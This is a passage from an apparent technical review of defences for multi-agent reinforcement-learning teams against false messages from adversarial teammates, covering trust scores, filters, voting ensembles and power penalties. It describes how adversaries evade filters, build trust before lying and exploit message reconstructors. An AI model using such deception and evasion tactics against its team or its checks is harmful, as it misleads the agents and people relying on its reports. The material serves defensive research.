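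The omniscient adversary learned to send messages that got past the filter. These messages raised the team's prediction error by 29% with the filter on and by 34% when Mitchell and colleagues switched it off, so the filter hardly weakened them. It helped by making the adversary give up more harmful messages, since the naive adversary's had raised the unfiltered team's error by 578%. Mitchell and colleagues argue that no filter can reliably catch every adversary without also harming honest teams, because a capable adversary can send messages arbitrarily close to honest ones. They would judge a filter by the damage from the worst attack that gets past it.

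The team's accuracy depended heavily on the assumed maximum number of adversaries. In a group of eight agents with cautious adversaries, a filter that allowed for only one adversary gave an accuracy of 76.8% when there was one, but 57.8% when there were two and 52.2% when there were three, both little better than guessing. A filter that allowed for three gave 75.1%, 73.7% and 70.7%, so overestimating the number when there was only one adversary lowered accuracy by just 1.7 percentage points.

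### The filter in the coverage task

Mitchell and colleagues also tried the filter in the coverage task, with one self-interested agent in a team of six. The next table shows how much of the free space the whole team had covered by step 58, by which time six perfect agents could have finished. The median filter in the last column takes the middle value of each feature across the neighbours' messages instead of adding the messages together.

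| Team | No filter | Gaussian process filter | Median filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperative | 71.9% | 70.4% | 50.9% |
| One naive adversary | 44.5% | 64.9% | 55.9% |
| One omniscient adversary | 52.6% | 56.5% | – |

Six cooperative agents that sent no messages covered 45.9%, so the median filter removed most of the benefit of communicating. The filter suppresses unusual messages, but an honest agent's message may be unusual because the agent has found something new. The Gaussian process filter barely reduced a cooperative team's coverage. With this filter, a naive adversary covered less ground than its average teammate, and Mitchell and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to the adversary's poor exploration.

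Against the omniscient adversary, the filter gained only about four percentage points over no filter, and a stronger adversary may have been possible. Mitchell and colleagues calculated the filter's weights during training as if every agent could hear every other, which they say made it harder for the adversary to learn manipulative messages. In the tests, agents heard only those within range. Fewer agents would hear an adversary trained under those conditions, and it might do more harm.

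### Checking a message against the receiver's own knowledge

A robot with no neighbours nearby may still have been to the place a message describes. In *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues give the example of an agent that hears that the target is at certain coordinates when it has already searched there and found nothing. Their method, ADMAC, scores a message by using the receiver's current observation $o_i$ and its memory $h_i$. The scores for the possible actions are

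$$v_i = B(h_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} w_i(m_j)\, M(o_i, m_j),$$

where $B$ scores the actions from the agent's own knowledge, $M$ scores them from a single message $m_j$, and the weight $w_i(m_j)$, between 0 and 1, is the message's estimated reliability. A softmax turns the totals into probabilities. Most networks blend messages together in ways that make it hard to isolate the effect of one, while this sum keeps them separate.

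For example, a robot's own knowledge gives room 3 a score of 1 and room 4 a score of 0, so it would choose room 3 with a probability of 73%. A false report then adds −2 to room 3 and +2 to room 4. If the robot gives the report full weight, the probability of choosing room 3 falls to 5%. If it gives the report a weight of 0.1, the probability falls only to 65%.

The reliability estimator learns from about 300,000 labelled examples. Yu and colleagues first trained the team without attacks, then ran it again with some messages replaced by random or deliberately harmful ones, and labelled every message. A message counts as reliable if it gives an above-average score to the action the agent would most probably have chosen with undisturbed messages. Whether a message is true therefore does not determine its label. The estimator learns how far to trust a message without modelling the sender.

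Yu and colleagues compared ADMAC with an undefended team, a team that trained against attacks and a team that followed the consensus of its messages. Each team had five agents, and the three tasks were finding food, reaching prey and collecting treasure. ADMAC performed best overall under four attacks that the estimator had not trained on, though three of them had the same aim as one of the training attacks. The consensus method did badly even without an attack because, like the median filter, it discarded information that only one agent had. The team did better still when Yu and colleagues replaced ADMAC's estimator with a hypothetical one that classified every message correctly. The labelling rule therefore seems sound, and the estimator's mistakes account for much of the remaining loss.

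All of these attacks altered messages at random, with the same probability for each message, so a sender whose message was false at one step might be honest at the next. An adversarial teammate could send false messages throughout the episode, and the estimator doesn't receive the sender's identity, which would help it detect the pattern. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that ADMAC is less robust when messages carry unique information, as they do in the beacon search.

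A third way to check a message is to predict it. *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Networks*, by Parada and Angeloudis, describes TrustCommNet, a defence for self-driving vehicles that communicate within 60 metres of one another. One network predicts a vehicle's next message from its position, its orientation and a memory of its past behaviour. A second network compares the prediction with the actual message and produces a trust score. If the score is below a threshold, the system blocks the message and can replace it with a reconstructed one.

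Parada and Angeloudis tested TrustCommNet against team members that altered their own messages by small amounts. They report that it suffered 50% less disruption on average and coped with most scenarios without earlier exposure to the attack. However, a message gives its receivers new information only if they could not fully predict it. If a vehicle reports a pedestrian whom nobody else can see, its true message may differ from the prediction as much as a false one would. Because the attackers made only small changes, the tests also don't show how the system would respond to a sender that invented an entirely different but ordinary scene.

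### Asking what an honest sender would do

A sender's later actions can cast doubt on a report that nobody could check when it arrived. *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (Piazza and Behzadan, 2023) bases a trust score on this. The receiver uses a simple form of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and intend. It works out what it would have done in the situation the sender reported and compares this with what the sender did.

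Let $s_j$ be the observation that sender $j$ reports, $a_j$ the action it then takes, and $\pi_i(s_j)$ the action that receiver $i$ would have taken after making the same observation. The gap in value is

$$\hat\rho = \hat V\big(s_j, \pi_i(s_j)\big) - \hat V\big(s_j, a_j\big),$$

where $\hat V$ is the receiver's estimate of how good an action is. If the gap is no larger than a chosen threshold, the receiver counts the action as consistent with the report. Otherwise it counts it as inconsistent. Comparing values instead of the actions themselves allows for a sender that picks a different but equally good route.

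The trust score $b$ starts at 1. After step $t$, with $C$ consistent and $D$ inconsistent actions so far, the receiver updates it by

$$b \leftarrow \begin{cases} b + \lambda\, C/t & \text{if the sender did what the receiver would have done,}\\ b - \lambda\, D/t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Piazza and Behzadan set the step multiplier $\lambda$ to 3.7. Their receiver uses the score as the probability of trusting the sender. The published algorithm sets no limits on the score, so the following example keeps it between 0 and 1.

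Suppose a self-interested teammate, A, is exploring a grid and reports honestly at first. At step 5, it reports that the corridor to the east is already covered, to keep others out, and then heads east itself. Given that report, the receiver would have gone west. The threshold for an inconsistent action is a gap of 1.

| Step $t$ | Value of the receiver's choice | Value of A's action | Gap | Change in trust | Trust afterwards |
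|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 | +1.85 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | +2.47 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 | +2.78 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | −0.74 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 | +2.47 | 1.00 |

The receiver detects A's false report without knowing what is in the corridor, but only after A has moved, so it fully trusts the report when it arrives at step 5. A single consistent action at step 6 then restores full trust in A. If A had contradicted its own report again at step 6, the receiver's trust in it would have dropped to zero.

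These large swings come from the multiplier. If between 27% and 73% of a sender's actions have been consistent, each update changes the score by more than 1, so the score depends only on the sender's latest action. A smaller multiplier would give more weight to the sender's history but make the score respond more slowly to the first lies.

### What the conduct test requires

The method needs more than an ordinary team would provide. Piazza and Behzadan assume that agents share a policy or can access one another's policies, because the receiver has to work out what an honest sender would do. A team of robots from different manufacturers would not meet this condition. Each agent must also keep its value estimate after training, when it would normally need only its policy. Senders must transmit readable observations along with their learned encodings, and a third party must verify the senders'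 locations. The receiver must also see what each sender does, so the method would not work for agents that are out of sight of each other.

The test works best against a sender that wants to profit from its lie. The self-interested agent reports the corridor as covered because it wants to go there, and going there reveals the lie. A teammate rewarded for the team's failure can act as if its lie were true. In the search task, robot 3 can report "here" from an empty room and stay there, just as an honest robot would if it had found the beacon. The gap is then zero, and robot 3 keeps its teammates' trust until they find the room empty.

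Piazza and Behzadan tested the method in the coverage task. They trained five cooperative agents for 6 million steps, then trained a self-interested agent against them for another 6 million, and then let the team re-adapt for 6 million more. In the tests, one self-interested agent joined three cooperative ones. Before re-adaptation, the conduct test did about as well as a message filter based on a variational autoencoder, a network that learns a compressed description of normal messages. After re-adaptation, only the conduct test still helped. This is probably because the team's messages had changed, so honest messages looked abnormal to a filter trained on the old ones, while the way a sensible agent behaves after a given observation had changed much less.

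Piazza and Behzadan extend this conclusion to the Gaussian process filter, but they did not test that filter. The filter that failed rejected any message whose compressed version exceeded a fixed size, much like the size limit that did poorly against the cautious adversary in the photograph experiment. Mitchell and colleagues kept the observation encoder fixed while they trained the team's policy. If a team re-adapted in the same way, a given observation would still produce the same message, and the Gaussian process filter should keep working better than the size limit. A team that can change its encoding during re-adaptation would have to retrain either filter.

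The self-interested agent was a naive adversary because it had learned its messages before Piazza and Behzadan added the conduct test. An omniscient adversary could choose a false observation that matched the move it already planned to make.

### Learning which neighbours to ignore

Agents can also use reward alone to learn whom to trust. In *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Fung, Hailes and colleagues (2022) studied agents on a square grid that had to agree on the value 1. Each honest agent starts at 1 with probability $p$ and at 0 otherwise. At every step it sends its value to its neighbours, then picks at random from its own value and those it has received. Unreliable agents always send 0.

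Even one unreliable agent can do great harm in such a team. An honest agent with four neighbours, one of them unreliable, copies that neighbour's 0 with a probability of one fifth at each step. The chance that it never does so in a 30-step episode is about 0.1%. It can later copy a 1 from another agent, but the unreliable agent never changes its value, so every agent that hears it, directly or through others, eventually ends up with 0.

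In the learned method, RLTC, each honest agent keeps a switch for every neighbour and ignores that neighbour's messages when the switch is off. All switches start on, and at each step the agent may flip one. It earns +1 if it and all its neighbours hold the value 1, and −1 otherwise. Over 20,000 training episodes, it learns which flips lead to higher reward.

Fung and colleagues tested teams of 9 and 16 agents in which none, 25%, 50% or 75% were unreliable, with 30 training runs for each setting. They measured success as the share of honest agents holding the right value. Success fell as the share of unreliable agents grew, but RLTC did significantly better than a team that trusted everyone. RLTC also did better when unreliable agents instead sent 0 or 1 at random. Performance stayed similar on grids of up to 100 agents with 25% unreliable.

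RLTC agents often set the switches wrongly. They trusted few neighbours, seldom trusted each other, and made choices that differed a good deal from those of an ideal team that knew who was reliable. The reward may be one reason. If "all its neighbours" includes the unreliable ones, as the definition suggests, an honest agent next to an unreliable one gets −1 at every step whatever it does, so it can't learn from the reward.

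Ignoring everyone would also be a good strategy in this task, because honest agents that kept their starting values would be right with probability $p$, which ranged from 70% to 100% in the experiments. Fung and colleagues did not test such a team, so it is hard to tell how much of RLTC's advantage came from recognising unreliable neighbours and how much from general distrust. Distrust cannot fully explain the advantage, because RLTC's success hardly changed with $p$, whereas isolated agents would have done worse as $p$ fell.

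RLTC involves messages, but an agent's decision to flip a switch does not depend on what its neighbours send, because its policy observes only the current position of its own switches. Each training run also kept the unreliable agents in the same places. An agent could therefore learn to ignore the neighbour on its left, which is close to the identified condition, but it could not learn to ignore whichever neighbour keeps sending 0. If the unreliable agents moved, it would have to learn again.

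### Distrusted allies and trusted adversaries

A trust score can fail by rejecting an honest teammate or by accepting an adversary. Piazza and Behzadan counted both errors and found more distrusted allies than trusted adversaries, so they describe their defence as prone to distrust. The counts exaggerate this tendency because there are more allies to misjudge. With three cooperative agents and one adversary, each cooperative agent judges two allies and one adversary, so equal error rates would produce twice as many distrusted allies as trusted adversaries. In a team of twenty with one adversary, a cooperative agent that misjudged 10% of each would on average distrust 1.8 allies and trust 0.1 adversaries.

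The harm from trusting a liar or distrusting an honest sender depends on how many others hold the same information. In the photograph experiment, Mitchell and colleagues set the filter so that honest senders received an average confidence of 0.9. This did no visible harm, probably because the other patches of the picture contained similar evidence. In their coverage task, six cooperative agents that exchanged no messages covered 45.9% of the grid by step 58, almost the same as the 44.5% covered by a trusting team with a naive adversary. Distrusting everyone could do as much damage there as trusting a liar, and would do so in every episode, even without an adversary. In Fung and colleagues' task, an agent's own starting value was usually right, so wrongly ignoring an ally did much less harm.

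ADMAC and the Gaussian process filter can reduce the harm from both mistakes by giving a doubtful message a partial weight. At a weight of 0.5, an honest message keeps some of its influence and a dishonest one loses some. TrustCommNet's threshold and RLTC's switches don't allow partial weights. However, a partial weight helps little when the receiver has to choose between two rooms, because the receiver will go to one or the other whatever the weight.

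### A sender that waits

A patient adversary can earn a Bayesian receiver's trust before telling an important lie. This strategy affects each trust score differently.

The conduct test of Piazza and Behzadan is the most vulnerable. The first inconsistent action at step $t$ lowers a sender's trust by $3.7/t$. After 36 consistent actions, a first contradiction at step 38 lowers the score only from 1 to 0.90, and the next consistent action restores it. The receiver has already calculated the gap in value, which measures how serious the contradiction was, but the rule records only whether the gap exceeded the threshold. If the penalty grew with the gap, one serious contradiction could outweigh many trivial consistent actions, though the receiver would still believe the first important lie.

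Some newer methods for language models also use past records. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), models weight their peers' answers by those peers' past performance. The worked episode suggests testing any score of this kind by measuring how much more likely a receiver is to believe one serious lie when the sender has a long record of easy, correct answers.

The Gaussian process filter looks only at the messages sent at one moment, so it gives a sender with a thousand true messages behind it the same confidence as a newcomer. Its confidence in a sender can fall almost to zero at once if the sender lies about something its neighbours can see. The drawback is that a liar also starts afresh at the next step. ADMAC doesn't keep a reputation for each sender either, but the receiver remembers where it has already searched, which makes some false reports easier to spot as an episode goes on.

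RLTC offers no protection after training. If a neighbour that was reliable throughout training starts sending false values, the honest agents will still go through the same sequence of switches.

Parada and Angeloudis came closest to testing a patient adversary. Their attackers altered a message only when a vehicle's policy strongly preferred one action over another, on the assumption that a mistake would then do the most harm. TrustCommNet's results therefore cover well-timed attacks, but not attackers that try to earn trust in advance or shift the system's predictions gradually with small changes.

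Mitchell and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of evidence by also considering a sender's earlier messages and checking whether its behaviour fits the observations it claims to have made. A liar would then have to agree with its neighbours' reports and act as if its own were true, which would rule out most lies that would benefit a self-interested agent. A hostile robot could still pass both checks by reporting "here" from a room that only it can see and then waiting there for help.

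## Limiting the harm that false messages can do

Even if a hostile robot passes every test of honesty, its team can limit the harm by never letting a few messages alone decide an action. The team then doesn't need to work out which sender is lying.

### Voting over small groups of messages

*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* proposes a defence called the ablated message ensemble (AME). During training, when every message is honest, each agent in a team of $N$ reads a random group of $k$ of the $N-1$ messages it receives at each step, and learns to act on those and its own history. After training, it runs the same policy once on every possible group of $k$ messages. If its actions are discrete, such as moves on a grid, it takes the action that the policy chose for the most groups. If they are continuous, such as a speed, it takes the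 median of the policy's choices.

Suppose that up to $C$ of the messages may be false, in any way the adversaries like. A group is clean if it contains no false message. For continuous actions, the defence requires more than half of the groups to be clean:

$$\binom{N-1-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

For example, a distributor decides how much stock to order after hearing from nine others. Seven honest distributors report demands of 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11 and 13 units, and two adversaries each report 100. The distributor's policy is to order the average of the reports it reads. The table shows what it orders for different values of $k$.

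| $k$ | Groups | Clean groups | Share clean | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 78% | 10 |
| 2 | 36 | 21 | 58% | 11.25 |
| 3 | 84 | 35 | 42% | 39.3 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 30 |

The honest reports average 10. With $k=2$, the two false reports raise the order only slightly. With $k=3$, most groups contain a false report, and the order is even higher than with no defence ($k=9$).

A smaller $k$ gives more protection but leaves the policy less information to act on. With nine messages, the condition allows $k$ to be as large as four if one message is false, but only one if three or four are false, and no value works if five are false. The condition doesn't depend on which messages the adversaries control, so the protection also holds against an attacker that picks the most influential ones, as in *Finding the Weakest Link*.

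The designer therefore needs some prior knowledge. In their poster on AME, *Certifiably Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Communication*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the messages are false. To choose the largest safe $k$, the designer also needs an upper limit on the number of false messages. This is the present condition with a known maximum number of adversaries. A designer who is unsure of the limit can train several policies with different values of $k$ and switch between them later.

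The limit applies to false messages, which may outnumber the adversaries because an honest teammate that believes a lie and repeats it also sends a false message. AME also needs to receive the messages separately. Blumenkamp and Prorok's agents received only a weighted total, so they could not have formed the groups.

### What the guarantee covers

For continuous actions, AME guarantees that the chosen action lies within the range of the clean recommendations. If more than half of the values are clean, the median must lie between the lowest and highest clean values. In the stock example with $k=2$, every clean pair recommends between 8.5 and 12 units, so no pair of false reports could have pushed the order outside that range.

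An action within the range is not always safe. If some honest messages recommend driving at 40 mph and others at 50, then 45 is probably fine. But if some recommend passing a pillar on the left and others on the right, the median may lead straight into it.

For discrete actions, the condition is that the winning action must have more votes than there are groups containing a false message. With nine messages, two of them false, and $k=2$, there are 15 such groups, so the winner needs at least 16 votes. At least one of those votes must then come from a pair with no false message. The agent can check this condition at every step by counting votes, without knowing who lied.

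One clean vote is weak support, though. Suppose one clean pair recommends a poor move and the other 20 clean pairs split their votes, with no more than seven for any one action. The adversaries can add their 15 votes to the poor move, which then wins with 16 and passes the check. So they can sometimes choose which clean pair's recommendation the agent follows, although they can't make it take an action that no clean pair recommends.

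This also weakens the guarantee about reward. If the conditions hold at every step, the agent's total reward under attack is at least the lowest total that its policy could have earned from random groups of honest messages, however unlikely the draws. Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with a room at each end, and some honest groups recommend the left room while others recommend the right. The adversaries could tip the vote left at one step and right at the next, so that the robot never reaches either room, even though some honest group recommended each move. Sun and colleagues describe the reward under attack as approximately equal to the reward without an attack, which is more than the theorem proves.

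The guarantee for continuous actions is

$$V_{\text{attacked}} \;\geq\; V_{\text{honest}} - \frac{\epsilon_R + \gamma V_{\max}\,\epsilon_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $V_{\text{honest}}$ is the expected return from random groups of honest messages, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest return possible. Any two actions within the clean range differ by at most a small amount $\epsilon_R$ in immediate reward, and by at most a small amount $\epsilon_P$ in their probabilities of leading to each next state, added up over all states.

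If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount $\gamma$ is 0.99, $V_{\max}$ can be as high as 100. If $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_P$ are both 0.01, the bound on the loss is also 100, so it rules out no possible loss. With a discount of 0.9, the same differences give a bound of 1 out of a possible 10. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly for short tasks, or when the honest messages nearly agree.

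### How the ensemble did under attack

*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* reports results for three tasks:

- nine agents search for food of their own colour and tell a teammate when they see food of that teammate's colour;
- ten distributors stock three products for 300 buyers and report the demand they have observed;
- nine agents each see small patches of a handwritten digit and exchange learned messages before guessing which digit it is.

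The attacker altered the messages to a chosen victim in the first two tasks and those to every agent in the third. In simpler attacks, it sent random numbers or rearranged the demand figures. In the strongest, it used reinforcement learning to find the messages that would reduce its victims' reward the most. AME used $k=2$ throughout, the largest value that satisfies the condition for two false messages. In the food and digit tasks, each agent receives eight messages, so if two are false, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain no false message.

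In the food and inventory tasks, AME earned about as much reward with one or two false messages as with none. With three, the guarantee no longer holds, but AME still outperformed an undefended team and a team that had trained against a learned attacker. Under strong attacks, those teams sometimes did worse than an agent that received no messages. In the digit task, AME remained accurate when six of the eight messages were random. Random messages rarely agree on a wrong answer, so they are much easier to withstand than six coordinated lies.

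In the food and inventory tasks, one agent's actions do not affect another's reward, which isolates the effect of messages. We therefore can't tell from the results how AME would cope with a teammate that also refuses to help with a shared task. The reward guarantee for discrete actions assumes that the other agents' policies are fixed, so it doesn't cover an adversary that changes its policy.

The number of groups grows quickly with team size, so AME can also vote over a random sample of them. In the food task with two false messages, AME did much better than the other defences even when it sampled only one pair. With one pair there is no vote, and the pair contains a false message 46% of the time. Some of AME's advantage may therefore come from learning to act on fewer messages.

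Sampling also makes the guarantee probabilistic. If the distributor samples nine of its 36 pairs at random, there is a 72% chance that most of the sample is clean. An episode of the inventory task lasts 50 steps, and the chance that most of the sample is clean at every step is less than one in ten million. The AME paper criticises an earlier voting defence because its probability of protection also shrinks as the number of steps grows.

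### Penalising reliance on one teammate

AME limits the influence of messages when the agent chooses an action. A team can also learn to avoid plans that a single teammate could ruin. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, define a teammate's power over an agent as the reward that the agent would lose if the teammate took its most harmful action for one step and then returned to normal:

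$$\text{power}(i,j) = V_i(\text{as planned}) - \min_{a_j} V_i(j\ \text{takes}\ a_j).$$

Agent $i$ then maximises its task reward minus $\lambda$ times this power, added up over the episode. If there are several teammates, Li and Dennis average the power across them.

In the two-door game, following a report earns 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, so the sender has a power of 1 over a listener who follows it. The penalised value of following is $1-\lambda$. A safe option worth 0.8 gives the sender no power, so the listener prefers it when $\lambda$ is above 0.2. The listener who knew the probability $q$ of an adversary also switched to the safe option when $q$ passed 0.2. Li and Dennis prove more generally that maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to playing a game in which, with probability $\lambda$, an adversary takes over a teammate for one randomly chosen step.

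The penalty has to apply in every situation the team might reach. If it applied only at the start, the agents would prepare for one harmful action but afterward trust the teammate responsible as though it could not happen again. Even when the penalty always applies, it accounts for only one harmful step at a time, while a real adversary may stay hostile for the whole episode.

Li and Dennis tested the penalty in a simulated kitchen where two cooks make soup. The team makes the most soup if one cook uses a shared pot, but the other cook can spoil that soup by adding the wrong ingredient. With $\lambda = 0.25$, both cooks learned to use their own, more distant pots. Their reward fell by 10%, from 104.9 to 94.4, and each cook's power over the other fell by about 60%.

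In a second version, a wrong ingredient caused an explosion that lost the team 100,000 points, and $\lambda$ was 0.0001. The penalised team again gave up about 10% of its reward. The average power of one cook over the other, which had been between 140,000 and 242,000 points, fell to less than 140. Another training method, which made one cook act harmfully at random with probability $\lambda$, failed because it produced too few examples to learn from. The successful method calculated the penalty at every step, but it needed a simulator that could go back and try a different action.

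### Power exercised through messages

The cooks saw everything and sent no messages. Piazza and colleagues extend the definition to communication by comparing the message an agent received with the worst one it could have received. In simplified notation, the sender's power is

$$\rho = Q_i(h_i, m_j, a_i) - \min_{m} Q_i(h_i, m, a_i),$$

where $h_i$ is what agent $i$ knows without the message, $m_j$ is the message, $a_i$ is the agent's action and $Q_i$ is its estimate of the return. Since the action is the same on both sides, the formula measures how far the message changes the agent's expectations. It doesn't directly measure the harm from a lie, which comes from changing the action.

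The experiments use a simpler rule. To the ordinary reward $r$, Piazza and colleagues add $\lambda$ times $r_{\text{adv}}$, the reward when both the message and the teammate's action are adversarial. Dividing the total by $1+\lambda$ does not change which policy is best, and it gives a weighted average:

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,r + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,r_{\text{adv}}.$$

The two experiments set $\lambda$ to 0.75 and 0.25, which gives the adversarial case weights of 43% and 20%. Because the rule makes the message and the action adversarial together, the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from preparing for false messages.

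In the first experiment, a red agent and a blue agent each control a door, and a third agent tells blue whether red is cooperative. The reward for opening both doors halves if doing so takes one extra step. A blue agent that trusts the message opens its door at once and earns 1 if red does the same. A blue agent trained with the penalty learned to wait a step to see what red did, so it could earn only about half as much. With a hostile red agent and false messages, it earned 0.497, while an agent trained without the penalty earned 0.368.

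The penalty loses much more with an honest team than it gains against a liar. If an ordinary blue agent earns 1 with an honest team and 0.368 against a liar, and a penalised one earns about 0.5 either way, the penalty helps on average only when the team faces a liar in more than roughly 80% of episodes. This estimate is rough because it is unclear from the published table whether red was cooperative when the penalised agent trained, or how the agent that earned 0.368 had trained.

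The second experiment had no such drawback. Three predators had 20 steps to find a prey on a 5-by-5 grid, and each could see only the cells around it. The table shows how often they succeeded.

| Messages in the test | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| None | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Piazza and colleagues chose environments with more than one acceptable solution, because the penalty can change a team's behaviour only if the team has an alternative. The grid is small enough that the predators can find the prey without help. Success means only that they found it in time, so the penalised team may have been slower.

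The penalised team trained only with cooperative teammates, and when it received adversarial messages in the test, it had no indication that an adversary was present. In that sense the agents were in the unsuspected condition, although the designer had built some suspicion into their reward.

With several teammates, the penalty can also miss a coalition. Suppose three senders would all report the same thing and the listener follows the majority. No single sender can change the result, so each has zero power, but any two could mislead the listener together. Piazza and colleagues acknowledge that individual power may not capture a coalition's power, which would take a lot of computation to include in training.

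### Practising without the most important channels

A team can also reduce its reliance on messages by training with some of them missing. An adversary in the simulator learns which channels most affect the agents' decisions at each step and blocks them, and the agents learn to finish the task without them. This is harder practice than losing messages at random, because if only one of nine channels matters at a given moment, blocking one at random affects it one time in nine.

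Agents that can cope with missing messages may still fail when they receive false ones. The predators without the penalty succeeded 84% of the time when they received no messages and never when the messages were adversarial. An agent can notice that a message is missing and rely on its own observations instead, but a plausible false message gives it no reason to do so. Training with blocked channels therefore helps against false messages only if it also teaches the agent to give less weight to the messages it receives.

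### Information that only one teammate holds

The main objection to these defences is that they may discard true information when only one teammate has it. In AME, an honest sender with unique information appears in as many groups as a single liar does, which is 8 of the 36 pairs when there are nine messages and $k=2$. A vote that treats every sender alike and outvotes one liar can therefore also outvote the only teammate who knows the answer.

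Suppose ten honest robots search for a beacon, one in each of ten rooms, and only the robot in room 5 sees it. The robot in room 10 uses AME with $k=2$, so its policy votes for a room based on each pair of reports from the other robots. If a pair includes "here", the policy votes for the room that report came from. Otherwise it votes for the lowest-numbered room that neither report has ruled out. The policy votes for room 5 on the eight pairs that include the report from that room. On 21 of the other 28 pairs, it votes for room 1, because those pairs don't include the report that room 1 is empty. The robot therefore goes to room 1, although the robot there has reported that it is empty. The choice also passes AME's check, because the 21 votes exceed the 15 pairs that two adversaries could have affected.

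A different rule for choosing between unsearched rooms could spread the other votes more widely and let room 5 win. The problem also disappears if several robots can see the beacon. AME assumes that honest messages usually contain overlapping information of this kind. The inventory task fits this assumption well because each distributor hears from about 30 buyers whose demand follows the same distribution.

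The food task is a better test, because only one teammate may have seen a particular piece of food. AME still made good use of honest messages there. One possible reason is that each agent keeps the latest message from every teammate, so several of them may have passed the food and reported it by the time the agent needs to know. Larger groups led to higher reward when there was no attack, so smaller groups do lose information. But the experiments did not vary how much the messages overlapped, so they don't show how quickly the loss grows as information becomes unique. The loss can be large, as it was with the median filter in Mitchell and colleagues' coverage task.

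*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* suggests removing suspicious messages before the vote so that the groups can be larger. With 30 agents and three false messages, $k$ can be at most 5, but removing one false message raises the limit to 8. The test runs a policy that reads one message at a time and flags any sender whose message leads to an action far from the median. In a trial with two attackers and six honest agents, the attackers stood out clearly. But an honest robot that is the only one to have found the beacon would stand out for the same reason.

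The power penalty does not treat all unique information this way, because its effect depends on both the value of a message and the risk of relying on it. In the two-door game without a safe option, guessing is worth 1/2, so the listener keeps following the sender until $\lambda$ exceeds 1/2. In the experiment with the red and blue doors, the agent that reported on red was also the only source of that information at the start, but the penalised blue agent stopped relying on its reports because watching the door gave the same information a step later.

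## Training the team alongside adversaries

An AME policy receives no false messages until after training. A designer can instead include adversaries in the team during training and let the agents learn how to respond. Blumenkamp and Prorok's teams recovered most of their lost reward this way during re-adaptation. The agents could have learned any of several responses that would explain this recovery, and some of those responses would fail as soon as the adversary changed.

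### What a team might learn

Agents trained alongside adversaries might learn to ignore one sender, such as the agent in a particular position on the team. They might instead discount everyone's messages and rely on their own observations, or act only on messages that fit what they have seen. The honest agents could also switch to a protocol that the adversary has not learned.

All four could earn the same reward against the adversary from training. To tell them apart, a researcher can freeze the trained team, replace one sender's message at a time and record how much the receiver's behaviour changes. This is positive listening, measured separately for each sender. The influence of sender $j$ on receiver $i$ is

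$$I_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi_i(a \mid h_i, m_j) - \pi_i(a \mid h_i, m'_j)\big|\Big],$$

where $h_i$ is everything else the receiver knows, $m_j$ is the message it received and $m'_j$ is one that the same sender sent in another episode. For example, if a robot goes to room 3 with a probability of 0.9 after "here" and 0.2 after "not here", and otherwise goes to room 4, the report has an influence of 0.7. The researcher can then move the adversary to another place in the team and measure the harm again.

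| What the team learned | Adversary's influence | Honest teammates' influence | After the adversary changes place |
|---|---|---|---|
| To ignore one sender | Near zero | High | The harm returns |
| To discount everyone | Low | Low | The team stays protected |
| To check messages | Low only where the receiver has contrary evidence | The same | The team stays equally protected |
| A new protocol | Low until the adversary learns the new code | High | The team stays protected for as long |

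Discounting everyone's messages also lowers the team's performance when no adversary is present, towards that of a team without messages. To detect a new protocol, the researcher can place an honest agent from before the retraining in a position that the adversary never occupied. If the agent's true messages now have little influence, the protocol has changed, as it probably did in Piazza and Behzadan's re-adapted team.

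### Repairing messages for a fixed team

In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, Xue, Qiu and colleagues kept the agents' policies fixed and trained only a filter on the communication channel, so the team could not change its protocol or learn to rely less on messages.

Their malicious agent moves as an honest agent would and works out the honest message $m$. It then sends

$$m^{\text{adv}} = (1-\omega)\,m + \omega\,\delta,$$

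where $\delta$ is a learned distortion and $\omega$ is its weight. In another version, it simply adds $\delta$ to $m$. The attacker learns by trial and error to minimise the team's reward, with a penalty for sending messages that are far from the honest ones.

The filter has a detector, which estimates the probability that each message needs repair, and a reconstructor, which tries to restore the messages the detector selects. The filter is trained to maximise the team's reward under attack, with access to the correct label and the honest version of every message. The reconstructor is also trained to leave honest messages unchanged, so that a false alarm does little harm. The agents never learn which teammate is malicious.

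The filter worked well against the attacker it was trained with. In a game where three predators had to catch prey together, the attacker reduced the team's return by 40% in one version and 33% in another, and the filter brought it back towards its original level. In a simple traffic task, the success rate fell from 99.9% to 87.2% under attack and rose to 96.4% with the filter. The effects in a harder traffic task went in the same direction but were smaller than the margins of error, which were 7 to 8 percentage points. When Xue and colleagues replaced either part of the filter with random choices, the team recovered poorly.

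They then froze the filter and retrained the attacker against it. The predators' return fell again, by about 30% and 20%.

An attacker can exploit a reconstructor by changing its attack. Suppose the honest message $m$ is 1 for "here" and −1 for "not here", $\omega$ is 0.6, and the attacker always chooses $\delta = -m$. It then sends $0.4m - 0.6m = -0.2m$, which has the wrong sign. A reconstructor that has learned this attack recovers $m$ by multiplying by −5. If the attacker switches to $\delta = -m/3$, it sends $0.2m$, which is weak but has the right sign. The reconstructor still multiplies by −5 and outputs $-m$, so the reconstructor itself makes the message false.

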